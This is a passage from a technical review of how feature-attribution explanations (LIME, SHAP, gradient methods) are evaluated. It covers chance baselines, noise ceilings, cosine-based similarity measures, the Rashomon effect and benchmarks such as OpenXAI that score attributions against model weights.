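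Another baseline is an average map from other inputs, which captures the tendency of important regions to lie near the centre. In research on where people look, *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) describes making one by smoothing the gaze positions from all images. An average over few images predicts new ones poorly, so a simple bump in the centre is an alternative. Another option is to change the measure to a variant of AUC that takes its unmarked points from places people looked at in other images. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* explains that a map showing only the centre then gets 0.5.

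If the average is taken over the method's own attributions, it contains information about the model, and the comparison tests only whether an explanation is specific to its input. A linear model's gradient is the same for every input, so it scores the same as its own average even though it is exactly right.

Beating a weak baseline can be misleading. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured how much of each map's highlighted region fell inside the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in heart ultrasounds. Random maps scored the same way gave a chance level of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children. For one network, the real maps scored 4.2 times chance in adults. But in 13% of cases, replacing either the ventricle or the highlighted region barely changed the prediction, and the maps in those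 cases still scored 2.4 times chance. The ventricle probably appears in much the same place in most recordings, so an average map from other patients would have been a better baseline.

### The noise ceiling

LIME makes random deletions, so it returns a different attribution each time it runs. Suppose each attribution is the true vector plus independent noise of the same length. With many features, the noise is nearly at right angles to the true vector, so the attribution is about √2 times as long as the true vector and has a cosine similarity with it of about 1/√2, or 0.71. Two such attributions of the same prediction have a lower cosine similarity with each other, about 0.50, because both contain noise.

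In general, if S is the squared length of the truth and N that of the noise, one run has a similarity of √(S/(S + N)) with the truth, and two runs have a similarity of S/(S + N) with each other. Averaging n runs divides N by n. If S and N are equal, the average of four runs has a ceiling of 0.89. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for comparing a model's predictions with repeated brain recordings.

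The ceiling for one run is therefore the square root of the agreement between two runs, so evaluators can estimate it without knowing the truth. When the final vector is an average over runs, they can split the runs into two halves, average each half, and compare the two averages. If the half averages have a correlation of r, then by the Spearman-Brown correction, two averages over the full number of runs would have a correlation of about 2r/(1 + r), and the ceiling is the square root of that value.

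Human references have a ceiling too. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026), 25 people rated how authentic images looked. The average ratings of two halves of the group correlated at 0.50, or 0.67 after the correction, so the ceiling is √0.67 = 0.82. Maier and colleagues describe the common mistake of omitting the square root, which would set the ceiling at 0.67. If the model's predictions also vary between training runs, the ceiling is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a model reliability of 0.91, the ceiling falls to 0.78.

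Ceilings can also be very high. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) estimated a direction inside a language model that separates harmful from harmless requests, and calculated that two estimates from separate halves of the data would have a similarity of 0.98 to 0.99. Although high, a score of 0.95 between two such directions would then suggest a real difference.

Repeated runs reveal only random error, because a method that always returns the same wrong vector agrees perfectly with itself. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that attribution maps were usually stable when they retrained the same type of network, but agreed only weakly across network types that predicted ratings about equally well.

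When the runs come from retrained models, low agreement may also reflect real differences between the models. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained nine versions of a speech classifier and compared which 20% of the input got the highest scores, so chance agreement is 20%. Agreement for LIME was barely above chance in most cases, and even Integrated Gradients stayed under 50% on most tasks. The classifiers had nearly identical accuracy, but they could still have relied on different parts of the recordings.

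Evaluators can report where a score falls between the chance level and the ceiling. If an attribution scores 0.55, an edge map used as the baseline scores 0.50 and the ceiling is 0.71, the attribution's score is 0.05/0.21, or about a quarter, of the way from the baseline to the ceiling.

The average score also needs a confidence interval, usually estimated by resampling the inputs with replacement many times and measuring how much the average varies. This works best on the difference between the method's and the baseline's scores on the same inputs, since some inputs are easier for both. The interval doesn't cover variation between training runs. For one protein in the DNA study, the interval was ±0.019, but the standard deviation between five training runs was 0.066.

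### Verbal thresholds

Factor analysis has a rule of thumb for interpreting cosine similarity. Researchers use factor analysis to summarise many questionnaire items by a few underlying factors, such as extraversion. Each item has a loading, a number that measures how closely it is tied to a factor. To check whether two samples produce the same factor, researchers compute the cosine similarity between its loadings in the two samples, which they call the congruence coefficient. By a common convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 mean fair similarity, and values above 0.95 mean that the factors are equal.

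*A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020) explains that these thresholds came from comparing coefficients with expert opinion. The thresholds therefore show when specialists consider two factors alike, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Significance tests haven't replaced them, because the tests often give significant results for factors known to differ.

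Chance levels vary in factor analysis too. Lovik and colleagues mention a vector of positive numbers that has a similarity of at least 0.67 with every reordering of itself. In *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, Korth and Tucker (1975) simulated unrelated factors, matched them as researchers match real ones, and tabulated the resulting coefficients.

The convention works badly for attributions. In the three-feature example, a vector that treats all features alike scores 0.96 and would count as equal to the reference. The lending attribution with three of four signs wrong scores 0.94 and would count as having fair similarity. A method whose noise is as large as its signal would score 0.71 and fail, even if its average over many runs were exactly right.

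A threshold is more useful when someone has checked what it predicts. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) scores how well several models' explanations of the same prediction agree, and calls scores above 0.7 high and scores below 0.5 low. It describes the score as a heuristic without statistical guarantees, but tests it on a further model. The new model's explanation agreed with the others 89% of the time when the score was above 0.7, and 34% of the time, barely above chance, when it was below 0.5.

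## Do two linear models with similar weights behave alike?

Two linear models with similar weights do not necessarily behave alike, because how closely their outputs match also depends on the data. Their outputs can be unrelated even when their weight vectors are almost parallel. Models can also produce almost the same outputs when their weight vectors are at right angles.

### The correlation of two models' outputs

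Let the models be f(x) = w·x + b and g(x) = v·x + c. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which has the features' variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The covariance of the two outputs is the sum of wi·vj·Σij over all pairs of features i and j, or wᵀΣv in matrix notation. By the same rule, the variances of the outputs are wᵀΣw and vᵀΣv. The constants b and c drop out. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

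corr(f, g) = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the multiple cancels, and the formula becomes the cosine similarity of w and v. No other covariance matrix makes the formula equal the cosine for every pair of models. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, and the covariance of their outputs is Σ12, so Σ12 must be 0 and the features uncorrelated. The weights (1, 1) and (1, -1) also have a cosine of 0, and the covariance of their outputs is Σ11 - Σ22, so the variances must be equal. The same argument works for any two features in a larger model.

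When features are correlated, the cosine between two models' weights can be far too low to reflect how similarly the models behave. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. One model has weights (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1). The cosine is 0, but each model simply outputs one of the features, so the outputs have a correlation of 0.95.

When the features have different variances, the cosine can greatly overstate how alike the models behave. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and the models have weights (1, 0.1) and (1, -0.1). The cosine is 0.99/1.01 = 0.98, but the covariance of the outputs is 1·1·1 + 0.1·(-0.1)·100 = 0, so the outputs are uncorrelated. The second feature has small weights but varies widely, so it accounts for half the variance of each output, and its weights have opposite signs in the two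 models. If the inputs are normally distributed, then for half of them one model's output is above its average while the other's is below. In the previous example, where the cosine was 0, this happens for only 10% of inputs.

The correlation between two linear models' outputs can differ from the cosine between their weights only by a limited amount. *The Generalized Wielandt Inequality in Inner Product Spaces* (2012) gives sharp bounds on how much a matrix can change the angle between two vectors. For linear models, the bounds depend on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. These eigenvalues are the variances along the directions in which the data vary most and least. A positive cosine c guarantees positively correlated outputs only if the ratio is below (1 + c)/(1 - c), which is 19 for a cosine of 0.9. This guarantee rarely applies in practice, because a single pair of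 features with a correlation of 0.99 makes the ratio at least 199.

### Units and standardisation

Suppose the second feature in the last example is a length in millimetres. Converting it to centimetres divides its values by 10, so its weight in each model must be 10 times as large to give the same outputs. The weight vectors become (1, 1) and (1, -1), and their cosine falls from 0.98 to 0, although both models give the same outputs as before. The same problem arises when an evaluator scores an explanation against one model's weights.

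Standardising the features solves the problem of units. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation multiplies its weight by that standard deviation, so the new weight is the effect of a change of one standard deviation, whatever the original unit. In the example with unequal variances, standardising gives a cosine of 0, which matches the correlation between the outputs. But standardising doesn't account for correlation between features. In the first example both standard deviations are already 1, so the cosine stays at 0 even though the outputs have a correlation of 0.95.

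Contributions don't depend on units, because multiplying a weight by the feature's distance from the baseline cancels the unit. But models that behave alike can still have very different contributions. If both features in the first example have mean zero, the models' contributions are (x1, 0) and (0, x2), which are at right angles whenever x1 and x2 are both nonzero.

When the models come from different data, the analyst also has to choose whose standard deviations to use. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares safety-related directions inside a base language model and its successor. Raw-scale cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across parts of the data for one model, because a few very large coordinates dominated them. Standardising each model by its own standard deviations would have put the two directions in slightly different coordinates,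 so the main comparison divides both by the base model's standard deviations.

### Weighting the cosine by the covariance

A covariance-weighted cosine accounts for both unequal feature variances and correlations between features. It replaces every dot product a·b in the cosine formula with aᵀΣb, where Σ is the feature covariance matrix, so for two linear models it equals the correlation of their outputs. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) name it after the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse of Σ because it compares data points rather than weights.

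The weighting makes a large difference for linear probes, which are classifiers that read information from a network's internal activations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect false statements and tested each one on other datasets. The activations had 8,192 coordinates, but most of their variance lay in fewer than 100 directions. The other directions hardly affect a probe's output, yet they count fully in the plain cosine. The weighted cosine between a probe and one trained on the test dataset predicted the first probe's AUC on that dataset with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. In the later study by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, which covers 24 datasets and three language models, the weighted cosine's R² was at least 0.93 in every condition, while the plain cosine's fell as low as 0.06.

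The weighted cosine should predict performance, because it is the correlation between the probe's outputs and those of another probe that already does the target task well. It also requires labelled data from the target task, which one could use to test the probe directly.

The weighted cosine measures how similarly two models behave on one data distribution. If the two features with a correlation of 0.95 become uncorrelated in a new population, the weighted cosine of (1, 0) and (0, 1) falls from 0.95 to 0. The weighted cosine can also be high when the models use different features. Suppose the first feature is a loan applicant's income and the second is the average income in the applicant's neighbourhood. The weighted cosine of 0.95 makes the two models look nearly equivalent, but a pay rise improves the applicant's score only under the first. The plain cosine of 0 reflects this difference,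 so it is the better measure here of whether the models rely on the same features.

The weighting also raises the scores that unrelated vectors get by chance. If the variance were spread evenly over 100 of the 8,192 directions, the weighted cosine of two random probes would have a standard deviation of about 0.1, compared with 0.011 for the plain cosine. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a related measure for weight matrices and estimates its chance level by applying the same data weighting to random matrices.

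### Different weights, equal accuracy

When features are correlated, linear models with very different weights can be equally accurate. Suppose the best linear model for two features with a correlation of 0.95 has weights (1, 1) and explains 60% of the variance in the label. Its outputs have a correlation of 1.95/√3.9 = 0.987 with those of a model that uses only the first feature. Because the best model's errors are uncorrelated with both features, the one-feature model, suitably scaled, explains 0.987² · 60%, or 58.5%, of the variance. A model that uses only the second feature also explains 58.5%, yet the cosine similarity between the weights of the two one-feature models is 0.

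With three or more features, there are infinitely many such alternatives. Waller, in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, calls weights "fungible" if they give the same squared error. Waller and Jones (2009), in *Locating the Extrema of Fungible Regression Weights*, show how to find the fungible weights with the smallest and largest cosine to the least-squares weights. The smallest cosine measures how different the weights could have been for a given loss of accuracy.

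Many models can be almost equally accurate yet work differently, which machine learning researchers call the Rashomon effect. Two such models' attributions can disagree even when both are faithful, so an attribution from another accurate model is a poor reference for faithfulness.

### A weighted cosine for SHAP vectors

In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) studied whether the explanations of such models converge as training data grows. They used five public datasets with between 100 and 18,876 records. For each dataset, they selected the three best of 17 model types, trained them on samples that doubled in size starting from 16 records, and computed SHAP values on separate test data. On the COMPAS reoffending data, the three models had accuracies between 0.851 and 0.853.

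They then measured how similar each model's explanation was to a consensus, the mean absolute SHAP values of all the models at the largest sample size. Similarity rose with sample size on three datasets, with Spearman correlations of 0.77 (COMPAS), 0.86 (diabetes) and 0.88 (heart disease). The trend was not significant on the German credit data, where the models did no better than guessing, or on the student data, where similarity was high from the start. Explanations from fewer than 128 examples varied widely.

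Two features of the design make convergence look stronger. Each model's explanation at the largest sample size is part of the consensus, so similarity to the consensus would tend to rise even if the models' explanations never came to agree. The selected models were also often similar in type. On COMPAS, all three were boosted ensembles, although a logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.850. On the heart data, all three fitted normal distributions to the classes.

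The similarity measure also favours high scores. Poiret and colleagues wanted to reduce the influence of unimportant features, whose order may be random. They took absolute SHAP values, multiplied each by the feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the samples, and computed the cosine of the results. (The printed formula averages over features instead, which would give every feature the same weight and leave the cosine unchanged.)

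Suppose two models give the SHAP vectors (4, 2, -1, 1) and (4, -1, 2, 1). The second and third features have opposite signs in the two vectors, and their order of importance is reversed. The cosine similarity is 13/22 = 0.59. Taking absolute values raises it to 21/22 = 0.95. Weighting those absolute vectors by the two models' average absolute scores, (4, 1.5, 1.5, 1), raises it to 0.99, while weighting each by its own absolute scores gives 0.97. A reader who saw only the 0.99 would not suspect that the models use two of the four features in opposite directions.

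Shared weights can lower the score. For the absolute-value vectors (3, 0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 1, 1, 1), they lower it from 0.25 to 0.13 because the vectors disagree about the most important features. But shared weights raise the chance level somewhat, from 0.64 to about 0.69 for the absolute values of normally distributed scores.

These weights also differ from covariance weights by ignoring correlation between features. If two features are correlated and two models each rely on a different one, the models' covariance-weighted cosine is near 1, but the weighted cosine of Poiret and colleagues can still be 0.

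### Where the disagreement comes from

The type of model can affect the explanation even when the predictions agree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares the SHAP vectors of four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only inputs for which all five predicted the same class. The Spearman correlation between two models' SHAP vectors was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On data about adults' incomes, SHAP attributed the predictions of XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, mainly to marital status, relationship and occupation, and those of the logistic regression mainly to education, sex and age. An auditor checking for sex discrimination could therefore reach different conclusions about two models that made the same predictions.

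The paper also argues that randomness in training plays no part, because two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1. But the two models were probably identical, because boosted trees are deterministic unless they sample rows or columns at random, as Bensmail (2025) points out in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*.

Randomness does matter for neural networks. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying the initial weights, the order of the data or dropout (the random disabling of units during training). On tabular data, varying the initial weights generally gave the lowest overlap between the networks' top features. It also gave the fewest networks close to the best accuracy, so having more good models does not necessarily mean more disagreement.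 Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap does not prove that the networks work differently.

Even logistic regressions trained on the same patients can rank genes differently, depending on how strongly training penalises large weights. Bensmail fitted 10,000 such models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points in average accuracy, and the mean cosine between their attributions was 0.83. But their lists of the top 50 genes had a Jaccard index of 0.505, so they shared about 34 genes. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly penalised models in 73 of 100 data splits, but was never in the top 50 for weakly penalised models.

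More careful training cannot fully remove this kind of disagreement. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete (without ties). If two features are interchangeable in the data, one training run can produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to both models must then change between runs. Keeping the ranking fixed means either getting the order wrong for one of the models or ranking the two features as tied. The paper also surveys 77 public datasets and finds unstable rankings in 68% of them.

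Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores. The average helps show which features the data support, but it may not describe any one model. Bensmail simulated 50 analysts who each averaged attributions over models with different penalties and reported the top 50 genes. For 43 of the analysts, the list combined genes typical of strong penalties with genes typical of weak ones more fully than any model they had averaged.

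## What does agreement with the known weights of a model show?

Agreement with a model's weights shows that a method recovers the model's sensitivities. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a method that correctly reports contributions may score no better than random numbers.

### Why test on transparent models?

The explained model's own parameters are the hardest reference to dispute. Anyone can read the weights of a linear regression, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what the model learned or ask people which features ought to matter. A low score can't mean that the model works differently from the reference, which makes it easier to tell whether the explanation is at fault. The test works on real datasets as well as artificial ones.

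Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* that any explanation method should first be tested against a model's known weights. They see no reason to trust a method on a black box if it cannot explain a linear regression.

### Reading contributions from three kinds of model

Rahnama and colleagues used 20 regression and 20 classification datasets. Their reference for each prediction is the set of terms that the model adds up.

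For a linear regression, these terms are the weights times the feature values, which are the contributions from a baseline of zeros.

A logistic regression computes the same kind of sum, z, and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(-z)). The log odds, log(p/(1 - p)), equal z, so they are a sum of separate terms, though the probability is not. The reference is again each weight times its feature's value. In one of the paper's examples, both features have a weight of 0.422 and the input is (1, 0), so the reference is (0.422, 0).

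The Gaussian naive Bayes classifier treats features as independent and normally distributed within each class. Its log odds are a constant plus one term per feature, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the feature value's density in one class to its density in the other. If a feature has mean -2 in the first class and 2 in the second, with variance 2/3 in both, a value of -2 contributes 4²/(2 · 2/3) = 12 to the log odds of the first class.

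The study compared these references with LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with the values from other records and averages the change in the output. For the classifiers, all three methods explained the log odds, the same target as the reference. The table gives the average Spearman correlations, which Rahnama and colleagues computed on absolute scores.

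| Explained model | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama and colleagues expected an accurate method to average about 0.7 or more on a dataset, and not less than 0.5. They conclude that LIME and SHAP meet this standard for linear regression, but that LIME, SHAP and permutation importance all fail it for the classifiers. They also conclude that nobody should rely on such explanations for high-stakes classification. The methods differed significantly only for linear regression, where SHAP beat permutation importance.

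### Why did the classifiers score so low?

The low scores for logistic regression are surprising, because its log odds are a linear function of the features, like the output of a linear regression. SHAP measures each feature's contribution relative to its mean, and the study standardised the numerical features, so their means are zero. SHAP should therefore match the reference almost exactly. Permutation importance should too, because replacing a feature's value with values from other records changes a linear output by the weight times (mean - value) on average. This is the contribution with its sign reversed, and taking absolute values removes the sign.

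The results for individual datasets suggest that categorical features lower the scores. Six of the 20 classification datasets have none, and on those the average scores for logistic regression are 0.84 for LIME, 0.68 for SHAP and 0.71 for permutation importance. On the other 14, the averages are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03.

One cause may be a difference in baselines. The study gave each category its own column, which holds 1 if the record belongs to that category and 0 otherwise. The reference gives a score of zero to every column that holds 0. SHAP compares the record with the average record, in which the column for a common category might be 0.4, so a 0 in that column gets a nonzero score. Both are legitimate ways to measure contribution, but they rank the columns differently.

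This probably doesn't explain the whole drop. When Rahnama and colleagues converted numerical features of artificial data into categorical ones, the scores of LIME and SHAP on logistic regression fell only slightly. Averages so close to zero could also come from matching the attribution's columns to the wrong columns of the reference. The paper suggests instead that LIME and SHAP do badly because they fit linear regressions to predicted probabilities, but this doesn't fit an experiment in which the two methods explained log odds. The failure on classifiers is therefore weak evidence against the methods.

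For naive Bayes, the baseline matters even when every feature is numerical. SHAP subtracts each term's average over the data and the reference does not, so the two can rank features differently even if the SHAP values are correct.

The averages also hide large differences between records. For LIME on the Adult income dataset, scores for individual predictions ranged from the lowest possible value to the highest.

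### How the measure and the preprocessing changed the order

For logistic regression, a different method came first on each of the study's three similarity measures. LIME came first by Spearman correlation. Permutation importance came first by cosine similarity, with 0.253 against 0.036 for SHAP and 0.008 for LIME. SHAP came first by a similarity based on Euclidean distance, with 0.503 against 0.495 and 0.484.

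The cosine figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. For linear regression, LIME and SHAP had average cosines of only 0.05 and 0.075, although their Spearman correlations were about 0.9. Permutation importance averaged -0.342, which is impossible if both vectors contain only absolute values. Some signs may have been kept when the cosines were computed, so these averages may not be comparable with cosine similarities from other work.

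Preprocessing also changed the order of the explanation methods, although it changed the classifiers' accuracy by at most three percentage points. With standardised features, LIME had the highest Spearman correlation on logistic regression (0.258, against 0.212 for SHAP). With min-max scaling, which makes each feature run from 0 to 1, LIME fell to 0.165 and SHAP rose to 0.239. With robust scaling, which uses the median and quartiles, LIME scored 0.192 and SHAP scored 0.298.

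Rescaling the features changes the reference. Multiplying a feature's weight by its value measures its contribution relative to zero, and each kind of scaling puts zero in a different place. Suppose the ages in a dataset run from 20 to 70 with a mean of 45. After standardisation, where zero stands for the mean, age contributes nothing for a 45-year-old. After min-max scaling, where zero stands for age 20, the same person's age contributes the effect of 25 years, even though the two models may make identical predictions. An evaluator who uses contributions as the reference should therefore check that the explanation method measures them from the same baseline.

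### Perfect gradients and a failing SHAP

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) used the model's weights as the reference in *OpenXAI*, an open-source benchmark for explanation methods. One of its tests uses HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 applications for credit secured on a home. A logistic regression predicts from 23 features whether an applicant will repay, with an accuracy of 72%. Agarwal and colleagues explained its predictions for 1,000 applicants and compared each attribution with the weights.

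| Method | Rank correlation | Top-feature overlap | Overlap with matching positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.682 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.029 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.029 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.046 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly perturbed copies of the input. The overlaps are averages over different numbers of top features. The paper describes an average over every possible number, but random scores would then get about 0.52. Their 0.149 is close to what one would expect from averaging over the top one to top six features, about a quarter of the total.)

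In the table, SHAP scores barely better than random, and plain gradients score perfectly. SHAP's low score doesn't reveal an error in SHAP, though Agarwal and colleagues call these scores "ground-truth faithfulness" and say that such findings can help to identify the limitations of explanation methods.

The gradient scores 1.000 by definition. The derivative of a logistic regression's probability with respect to feature i is p(1 - p) times the feature's weight. Since p(1 - p) is positive and the same for every feature, the gradient always points in the same direction as the weights, and its ranks, signs and top features match theirs. SmoothGrad averages vectors that all point in this direction, so it matches too. For these methods, the test can detect little besides software bugs.

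SHAP and gradient times input both return contributions, which may explain why their scores are almost the same. The signs support this explanation, because whenever one of their top features was also a top feature by weight, it had the same sign as the weight. Contributions have the same signs as the weights if every feature value is non-negative and the baseline is zero. OpenXAI scales its features to between 0 and 1, so SHAP probably used a baseline of zeros here and computed much the same quantity as gradient times input.

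Integrated Gradients normally returns contributions as well, but it scored perfectly because Agarwal and colleagues ran it with the option `multiply_by_inputs` set to false. This omits the last step, which multiplies the average gradient along the path by each feature's change from the baseline. For a logistic regression, that average gradient is a positive multiple of the weights. With the multiplication and a baseline of zeros, each score would be a positive constant times the feature's weight times its value. The ranking would then be the same as that of gradient times input, and the rank correlation would fall from 1.000 to 0.291.

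LIME is the only high scorer for which the test was informative. It had to estimate the weights from the model's outputs on 1,000 random samples around each input, and it mostly succeeded. It estimated sensitivities because it ran on the continuous features, without on/off switches.

### How far apart can two correct answers be?

The two correct answers for the small model f(x) = 2·x1 + x2 in the first section had a cosine similarity of -0.12. Whichever one the evaluator uses as the reference, the methods that return it get a perfect score, and the other correct methods score lower than a random vector would on average.

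| Method | Cosine with the weights (2, 1) | Cosine with the contributions (-2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1 | -0.12 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP | -0.12 | 1 |

The size of the gap depends on the data. Suppose a linear model has many features, no few weights dominate, and the feature values are independent of the weights, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The cosine similarity between the weights and the contributions from zero is then about

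μ / √(μ² + s²)

If the feature values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected similarity is 0.5/0.577 = 0.87. If the features are standardised, their mean μ is 0 and so is the expected similarity, which means that exactly correct contributions score at chance level against the weights.

The gap also varied widely across OpenXAI's datasets. Gradient times input computes the contributions of a linear function exactly, but its rank correlation with the weights was -0.05 on the Pima diabetes data, 0.29 on HELOC and 0.90 on an artificial dataset. These differences come from how the feature values combine with the weights, not from how well the method works.

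### Is one reference for every input a mistake?

Rawal and colleagues object to using the weights as a reference for local explanations. Under their principle of local contextualization, an evaluation should not always score an unchanged explanation above a changed one when the input changes. Using a fixed weight vector as the reference violates this principle, because a method that returns that vector for every input gets the highest score. Rahnama and colleagues similarly object that OpenXAI evaluates local explanations against a global one.

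Rawal and colleagues also argue that if a model has weights 0.7 and 0.3, every explanation that gives both features positive scores and ranks the first one higher gets the same score on all the top-feature and ranking measures they examine. The scores would stay the same if the model's weights were (0.99, 0.01), (0.99, 0.98) or (0.02, 0.01), although the second feature hardly matters with weights (0.99, 0.01) and matters almost as much as the first with (0.99, 0.98).

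This is a good argument against relying on ranks alone, but not against using a fixed reference. Cosine similarity depends on the proportions, and the explanation (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.92, 0.93 and 0.998 against those three weight vectors. But cosine similarity doesn't distinguish the first two models either, because the explanation's direction lies about midway between theirs.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rule of Thumb* that OpenXAI's reference favours gradients and LIME, which they consider undesirable because these methods give identical explanations for different inputs. To illustrate this, they took an OpenXAI classifier trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and looked for pairs of defendants who differed in at most two features but got different predictions. In the pair they show, the defendants differ in age and length of stay. SHAP's scores for these features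 changed from one defendant to the other, while LIME's and the gradient's did not. Rawal and colleagues consider the unchanged scores a failure because they think a feature that changes the prediction should change in importance.

For sensitivities, however, a constant answer is correct. Suppose the small model's output must be positive for approval. At (-1, 3) the output is 1, and at (-2, 3) it is -1, so the change in the first feature turns an approval into a refusal. The feature's contribution falls from -2 to -4, but its sensitivity is 2 at both inputs, since raising it by one unit always adds 2. A method that reported different sensitivities for the two applicants would be wrong. Rawal and colleagues justify their principle by noting that a model's behaviour can vary across the data. That is true of most neural networks, whose gradients also vary, but a linear model responds to a unit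 change in the same way everywhere.

Rawal and colleagues also have a stake in the matter, because *Rule of Thumb* proposes its own method. In the method's linear form, a feature's score is a fitted slope times the feature's value, plus a constant, so the score changes with the input, as a contribution does. They report that the method behaves like SHAP, and they chose not to report OpenXAI's official scores for it.

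The weights are therefore a valid reference for a user who wants to know which feature would move the output most per unit of change, but not for a refused applicant who asks why her score is lower than the average applicant's, because that answer depends on how her values differ from the average. Calling OpenXAI's scores "agreement with sensitivities" would be less misleading, though the scores would still depend on the units of the features. With features scaled from 0 to 1, a weight gives the effect of moving a feature from its minimum to its maximum. That change may be impossible for age and easy for the number of open accounts.

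### Transparent models that are not linear

A linear model has no curves or interactions, so several researchers have used more complicated models that are still known exactly. Guidotti (2021) built classifiers from formulas. As Rahnama and colleagues describe the procedure, a program generates a polynomial, which may include sines and cosines. For each input, the program finds the nearest point on the boundary between the classes and uses the formula's derivatives there as the reference. Guidotti scored attributions against this reference by cosine similarity and found that they became less accurate as the number of features grew.

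Guidotti's reference is also a sensitivity, so it puts methods that return contributions at a disadvantage. It is computed at the boundary, so even the exact gradient at the input can score below 1 when the formula is nonlinear. If the formula is linear, its derivatives are the same everywhere, and every input gets the same reference.

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) took their references from the models' additive structure, as Rahnama and colleagues did. However, their models included formulas, neural networks and generalised additive models, in which each feature's effect can be a curve. They tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on thousands of artificial tasks and several real ones. Every method eventually misattributed importance, especially when features interacted. Some of this error may be unavoidable.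 If a model contains the term x1·x2, its contribution belongs to both features together, so any method that gives one score per feature has to divide it by some rule.

Aldeia and de França, who paired cosine similarity with squared error, built their benchmark on 100 physics equations. They fitted several kinds of regression model to data from each equation, including symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. SHAP and a method based on partial derivatives gave the most robust explanations, while Integrated Gradients was unstable only for tree-based models. Gradient methods are poorly suited to trees because a tree's output changes in steps, and the gradient is zero between the steps.

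### Does success on a simple model carry over?

Rahnama and colleagues argue that a method which is inaccurate on simple models is very unlikely to be accurate on complex ones. They do not claim that accuracy on simple models carries over to complex ones. Their argument is plausible, but they did not test it, since all their models were additive.

A method that scores well on a linear model may not do so on other models. Gradient saliency got a perfect score on HELOC's logistic regression, but it misses a feature's effect wherever the output has levelled off. A linear model's output never levels off, so testing on one cannot reveal this weakness. Such a test also cannot help anyone choose between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, which agree on every linear model if they share a baseline but can divide the credit differently on other functions.

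A method that works on linear models is more likely to work on a complex model if that model is close to linear where the data lie. Someone with access to the model's gradients can check this by comparing them at many inputs. If the gradients all point in nearly the same direction and have similar lengths, results from linear models are a reasonable guide. If they vary widely, the method should also pass tests on known functions that flatten out and contain interactions between features.

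A low score on a simple model is a reason to distrust an explanation method on a more complex model only if the method made a real mistake on the simple one. SHAP's rank correlation was 0.291 on HELOC, but SHAP made no evident mistake on the logistic regression, so this score is no reason to distrust it on a neural network.

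## What does agreement with the data's true features or with human judgement show?

Agreement with the features that determine the correct answer, or with those that people consider relevant, shows that an attribution looks right for the task. It is evidence of faithfulness only if the model also relies on those features, which needs separate evidence because neither reference comes from the model.

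### When a model doesn't use the features that made the data

Whoever writes the program that labels artificial data knows which features determine the labels. Those features could serve as a reference for models too complicated to read, but Agarwal and colleagues explain that a model may use other features instead. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model trained on these data may use C and D and still be very accurate.

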